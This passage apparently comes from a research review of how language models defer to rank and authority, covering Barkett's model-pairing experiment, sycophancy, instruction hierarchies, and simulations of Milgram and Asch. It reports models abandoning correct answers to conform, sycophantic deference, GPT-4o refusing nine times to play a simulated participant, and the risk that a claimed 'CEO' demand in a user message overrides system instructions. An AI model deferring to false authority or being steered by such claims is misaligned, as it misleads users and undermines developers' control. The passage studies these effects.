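| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-3.5 Turbo | First is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

The 35-point gap in the top row is far too large to be due to chance. The senior model deferred about 18 points less than the equal pair, and the junior model about 15 points more.

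The prompts called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot whose prompts described only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points, which could be due to chance. Barkett concludes that models respond to instructions about authority more than to social signals. This is plausible, but the main experiment added the titles and the instruction together, so it can't show which mattered.

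The junior model's deference also may not be a bias, because Barkett's junior models were told that their partner was an expert in the task. In the original research, the Air Force sergeants' task had nothing to do with rank.

Barkett's other main conclusion is that real differences in ability outweigh assigned status. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 77.9 per cent of trials when it had the same status as its partner, and still deferred in 74.1 per cent when it was the senior partner. But GPT-4.1 nano, the stronger model, deferred to its weaker partner almost as often. If the models were responding to ability, the weaker one should have deferred much more often. The printed prompts also don't identify the partner model, so each model would have to judge its partner's ability from a single number.

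A simpler explanation is that two copies of the same model often give exactly the same rating. The human studies count how often people yield as a share of disagreements, but Barkett used all trials, and a model can't move towards a partner that already agrees with it. Suppose every model gives way in 76 per cent of disagreements, whoever its partner is. If identical models disagree in 57 per cent of trials and different models disagree in nearly all of them, the deference rates would be:

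Identical models: 0.57 × 0.76 ≈ 43%

Different models: 1.00 × 0.76 = 76%

These are close to the rates in the equal-status rows, even with no difference in how the models respond to ability. Counting the ties in the recorded trials would test this explanation. Ties can't explain the 35-point gap, though, because both models in a pair face the same disagreements.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate stayed between 74 and 78 per cent whatever its status, so it may respond little to prompts of this kind. Barkett could have checked this by pairing two copies of the model, one as senior and one as junior. The thesis is therefore good evidence that an explicit ranking affects GPT-4.1 nano, but weak evidence that ability outweighs status.

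### Job titles and the order of instructions

Researchers also disagree about whether a claim of expertise affects sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with a stated opinion. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) responds to a study in which describing a person as a beginner or as advanced changed the sycophancy rate by at most 4.4 per cent. It argues that those descriptions gave a level of skill but not a socially recognised position. Its own prompts attribute an answer to someone with a relevant role, such as a board-certified physician for a medical question. They also use the third person, because a model may discount a user who writes "I am a professor".

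This argument fits Barkett's pilot, where descriptions of expertise also had little effect. But under this argument the larger effects come from the social role, while Barkett attributes them to the instruction. An experiment could settle the question by prompting models with the title alone, the instruction alone, both or neither.

A physician is also more likely than a layperson to be right about medicine, so the experiment would need questions that the model answers correctly by itself. An older design, in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), comes close to this. A model playing a student answers a multiple-choice question, and then its teacher, "an expert", says the answer is B. Some of the questions have known answers and others do not. If the student model abandons a correct answer that was not a guess, it has probably given the teacher too much weight.

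Claims of authority can also conflict with how developers want models to prioritize instructions. Developers want the system message, usually written by whoever built the application, to take priority over the user's message. In an example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system message specifies at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. A model that follows the developers' priorities writes at least ten.

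The same paper uses tests from Geng and colleagues in which one user message contains two conflicting demands. One test attributes the demands to a chief executive and an intern, and another attributes conflicting recommendations to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog. The formal order can't settle either conflict, since the user sent both sides. If a model favours the chief executive however researchers arrange the message, it must be using what it has learned about chief executives and interns.

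That habit could work against the formal ranking of messages. A user who writes "the CEO requires fewer than five sentences" gives the model a social reason to follow the lower-ranking message. Following it may be right if the CEO really asked, but anyone can type those words. Researchers could measure the conflict directly by putting the CEO's demand in the user's message and the opposite demand in the system message.

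### Simulating Milgram's experiment

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) used a language model to simulate Milgram's 1963 experiment. The model described what a named participant, such as Ms Wagner, did after each question, rather than taking part as itself. In response to another prompt, the model classified this action as giving a shock or not, and a program then added the scripted response of the learner or the experimenter.

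Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the final shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). That difference could be due to chance. As in the real experiment, refusals jumped at 300 volts. The result is now old, as it came from a GPT model that predates ChatGPT. *PAVE* (2026) mentions GPT-4 when describing this result, but Aher and colleagues used GPT-4 only in a different test.

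The simulation was much more accurate than the Yale students' prediction. But the students didn't know the result, while the model had almost certainly encountered it in training, as Aher and colleagues acknowledge. So they also tested a new scenario about harmful obedience. A model can't respond to a new scenario by copying the details of Milgram's study, but it may still have learned that people in stories like this usually obey.

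*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports a later simulation that gave the simulated participants different personalities, with 50 participants in each condition. GPT-4o's participants stopped at an average level of 29.4 when the prompt described no personality, 33.9 when it made them as disagreeable as possible and 5.5 when it made them as agreeable as possible. In the same three conditions, participants simulated by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 averaged 33.4, 35.4 and 24.7.

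"Agreeable" could mean kind to the learner or cooperative with the experimenter, and GPT-4o seems to have acted on the first meaning. The paper concludes that the models failed to behave in line with their assigned personalities. GPT-4o also refused nine times on safety grounds when it had no personality description. In these refusals the model declined to play the participant at all, which is different from playing a participant who defies the experimenter.

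### Does the model recognise the experiment?

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether naming a famous experiment changes the result. The experiments included Asch's test of conformity but not Milgram's experiment. In the Asch test, five scripted speakers gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. Some prompts called this a replication of Asch's experiment, and others presented it as a routine group task.

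OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name Asch's experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3 per cent of trials, compared with about a third for Asch's participants. In some answers, the model stated the correct length and then chose the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

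In another version, the models matched strings of invented symbols instead of lines. Here, gpt-oss-120B had a conformity rate of 39.2 per cent when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines but only 3.8 per cent with symbols. This suggests that the Llama model was partly recalling the textbook case.

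The name may also have worked as an instruction. A model given the name "Asch conformity experiment" could conform because the prompt contains the word "conformity", even if it has no information about Asch. Bose proposes giving the wrong name to see whether the behaviour depends on the name or the task, but hasn't yet run that test.

These results don't show that Aher and colleagues' model was recalling Milgram's experiment. Their prompt described a study of memory and learning, and in Bose's experiment the textbook task produced no conformity when it wasn't named. But Milgram's shock generator is easy to recognise, and asking a model to write what a participant did invites recall more directly than asking it to judge a line. A high obedience rate in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a harmful instruction.

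A persona can also affect whether a model takes part. In a task that involved dividing points between two groups, gpt-oss-120B refused in 23.8 per cent of trials in one condition when it had no persona, compared with 2.5 per cent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 per cent with a disagreeable one. Every model in the 2026 study of four effects had a persona, so this is another reason not to apply that study's compliance rates to a model in its ordinary assistant role.

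Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the most capable available. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tests a different way of gaining compliance, in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for something smaller.

The study is also useful for judging how far to trust model judges. In the main experiment, two model judges gave the same label to between 96.8 and 99.7 per cent of each model's answers. In a smaller set of 36 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol they agreed on 86.1 per cent, which sounds high but isn't. Suppose each judge gave one label to 90 per cent of answers at random. They would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

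Kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

The study's own kappa was 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Harmful compliance is usually rare, so studies of it should report kappa as well as percentage agreement. Even a high kappa between two models wouldn't show that either agrees with people.

### What models do when nobody mentions rank

People often show power through tone, without stating their rank. Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Place*, tested whether models respond to such hints in Chinese prompts. The six models were GPT-4o and five from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. The researchers had a model rewrite 500 neutral questions, each in eight styles that varied in how powerful, emotional and knowledgeable the writer sounded.

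In one example, a user wants to know what a biological clock is, but asks, "What is this garbage?" and demands only the main point. The model replies with a textbook definition. When a system message tells it to be submissive and concise, it says only that the clock is a sleep timer in the brain.

Tian and colleagues found that, without instructions, the models tended to give similar, cautious answers to powerful-sounding users. The models adapted much more when given instructions. This fits Barkett's finding that models respond strongly when a prompt specifies how they should treat a partner.

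However, the instructions described the same strategies that the scoring rewarded. A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and its criteria for powerful users favoured efficiency and deference. A model that answered rude and polite people the same way would therefore lose points, although many people would consider that good behaviour. The test shows that models can defer when told to, but it doesn't show whether they should defer unprompted.

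Models may also sound deferential when nobody in the conversation has power over anyone else. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three models what someone would say about a friend's poem, presentation or other work. The models hedged and used indirect language more than people did, even when their feedback was positive.

In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers take more care with hearers who are powerful or distant, so a person who hedged as much as these models might seem to be addressing a superior or a stranger. Zhao didn't vary the speakers' rank, so the study can't show whether the models hedge even more with a superior.

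Evaluators preferred the models' answers to people's in 66 per cent of comparisons, but a simple program could tell the two apart about 83 per cent of the time. The models' answers were evidently pleasing to read but not very human, so a researcher has to decide whether to aim for answers that people like or answers that resemble what people write.

### Should a model behave like a person?

The 75 per cent obedience rate that Aher and colleagues found is a success if the aim is to predict how people behave, but it would be alarming in a model that controlled a real machine.

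The best arguments for making models behave like people come from training and research. An airline might have a model play a nervous first officer so that captains can practise noticing hints. A first officer who always stated the danger plainly would be easier to work with but would teach the captains little. Aher and colleagues suggest that accurate simulations could help researchers plan experiments that would be too harmful or expensive to run on people.

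Early results gave this idea some support. Aher and colleagues describe work by Argyle and colleagues (2023) suggesting that models could represent different groups of voters when prompts gave details such as race and party. When Aher and colleagues simulated a bargaining game, a model accepted and rejected offers at rates close to people's. These studies used models that are now several years old, and Aher and colleagues point out that predicting survey answers may be easier than predicting behaviour.

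A model can match people on average and still exaggerate differences between groups. In the bargaining game, simulated men accepted an unfair offer of $2 out of $10 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 per cent of the time. Studies of people have not found a consistent difference like this. A model could exaggerate the difference between bosses and subordinates in the same way, because it has learned from fiction and stereotypes as well as from real conversations.

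Another objection is that a model's answers vary too little. Bose found that repeated answers from one model were much more alike than answers from different people. In Zhao's multiple-choice test, people spread their answers over several options, while models usually chose the same one each time.

Some measures of realism would miss this problem. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes research on economic games that scored each answer by how common it was among people. On average, the model's answers scored higher than people's own. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, 65 per cent of people obeyed. By the same measure, a model that always obeyed would average 0.65, while a randomly chosen participant would average 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55. The model would score higher even though it never refused, as 35 per cent of the participants did.

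Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at simulating people. Aher and colleagues asked models to simulate people estimating obscure facts, such as the melting point of aluminium. The people simulated by ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually gave exactly the right answer, which real people rarely do. Similarly, a model that has learned to ignore rank might be unable to play someone who is afraid of their boss.

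When a model gives advice or does delegated work, deferring to rank is a fault if it makes the answer worse. A model that checks prescriptions should object to a double dose whether a student nurse or a senior doctor enters it. But some speakers do know more than others, so the right standard is accuracy. A model could be influenced by rank as much as people are, or not at all, and still give inaccurate answers.

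Barkett's experiment could be scored by this standard. Making GPT-4.1 nano the senior partner cut its deference to GPT-3.5 Turbo from 75.7 to 37.1 per cent, and Barkett worries that such a model might ignore useful corrections. But it might also have been right to resist a weaker partner. Each film review was labelled positive or negative, so a researcher could check whether the ratings became more or less accurate after the models saw each other's answers.

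A model can adapt to a user's rank without doing harm, for example by giving an impatient manager a shorter answer that contains the same facts and warnings. But it fails if it agrees with the manager's mistake or relaxes a safety rule. Tests that give one score for "social adaptation" can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should score style separately from content.

One model could in principle serve both purposes by treating people alike in its ordinary work and imitating human deference only when someone asks for a simulation. But a role can change more than the style of an answer, as gpt-oss-120B's refusals show. Developers who want realistic role-play would therefore need to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests while in character.
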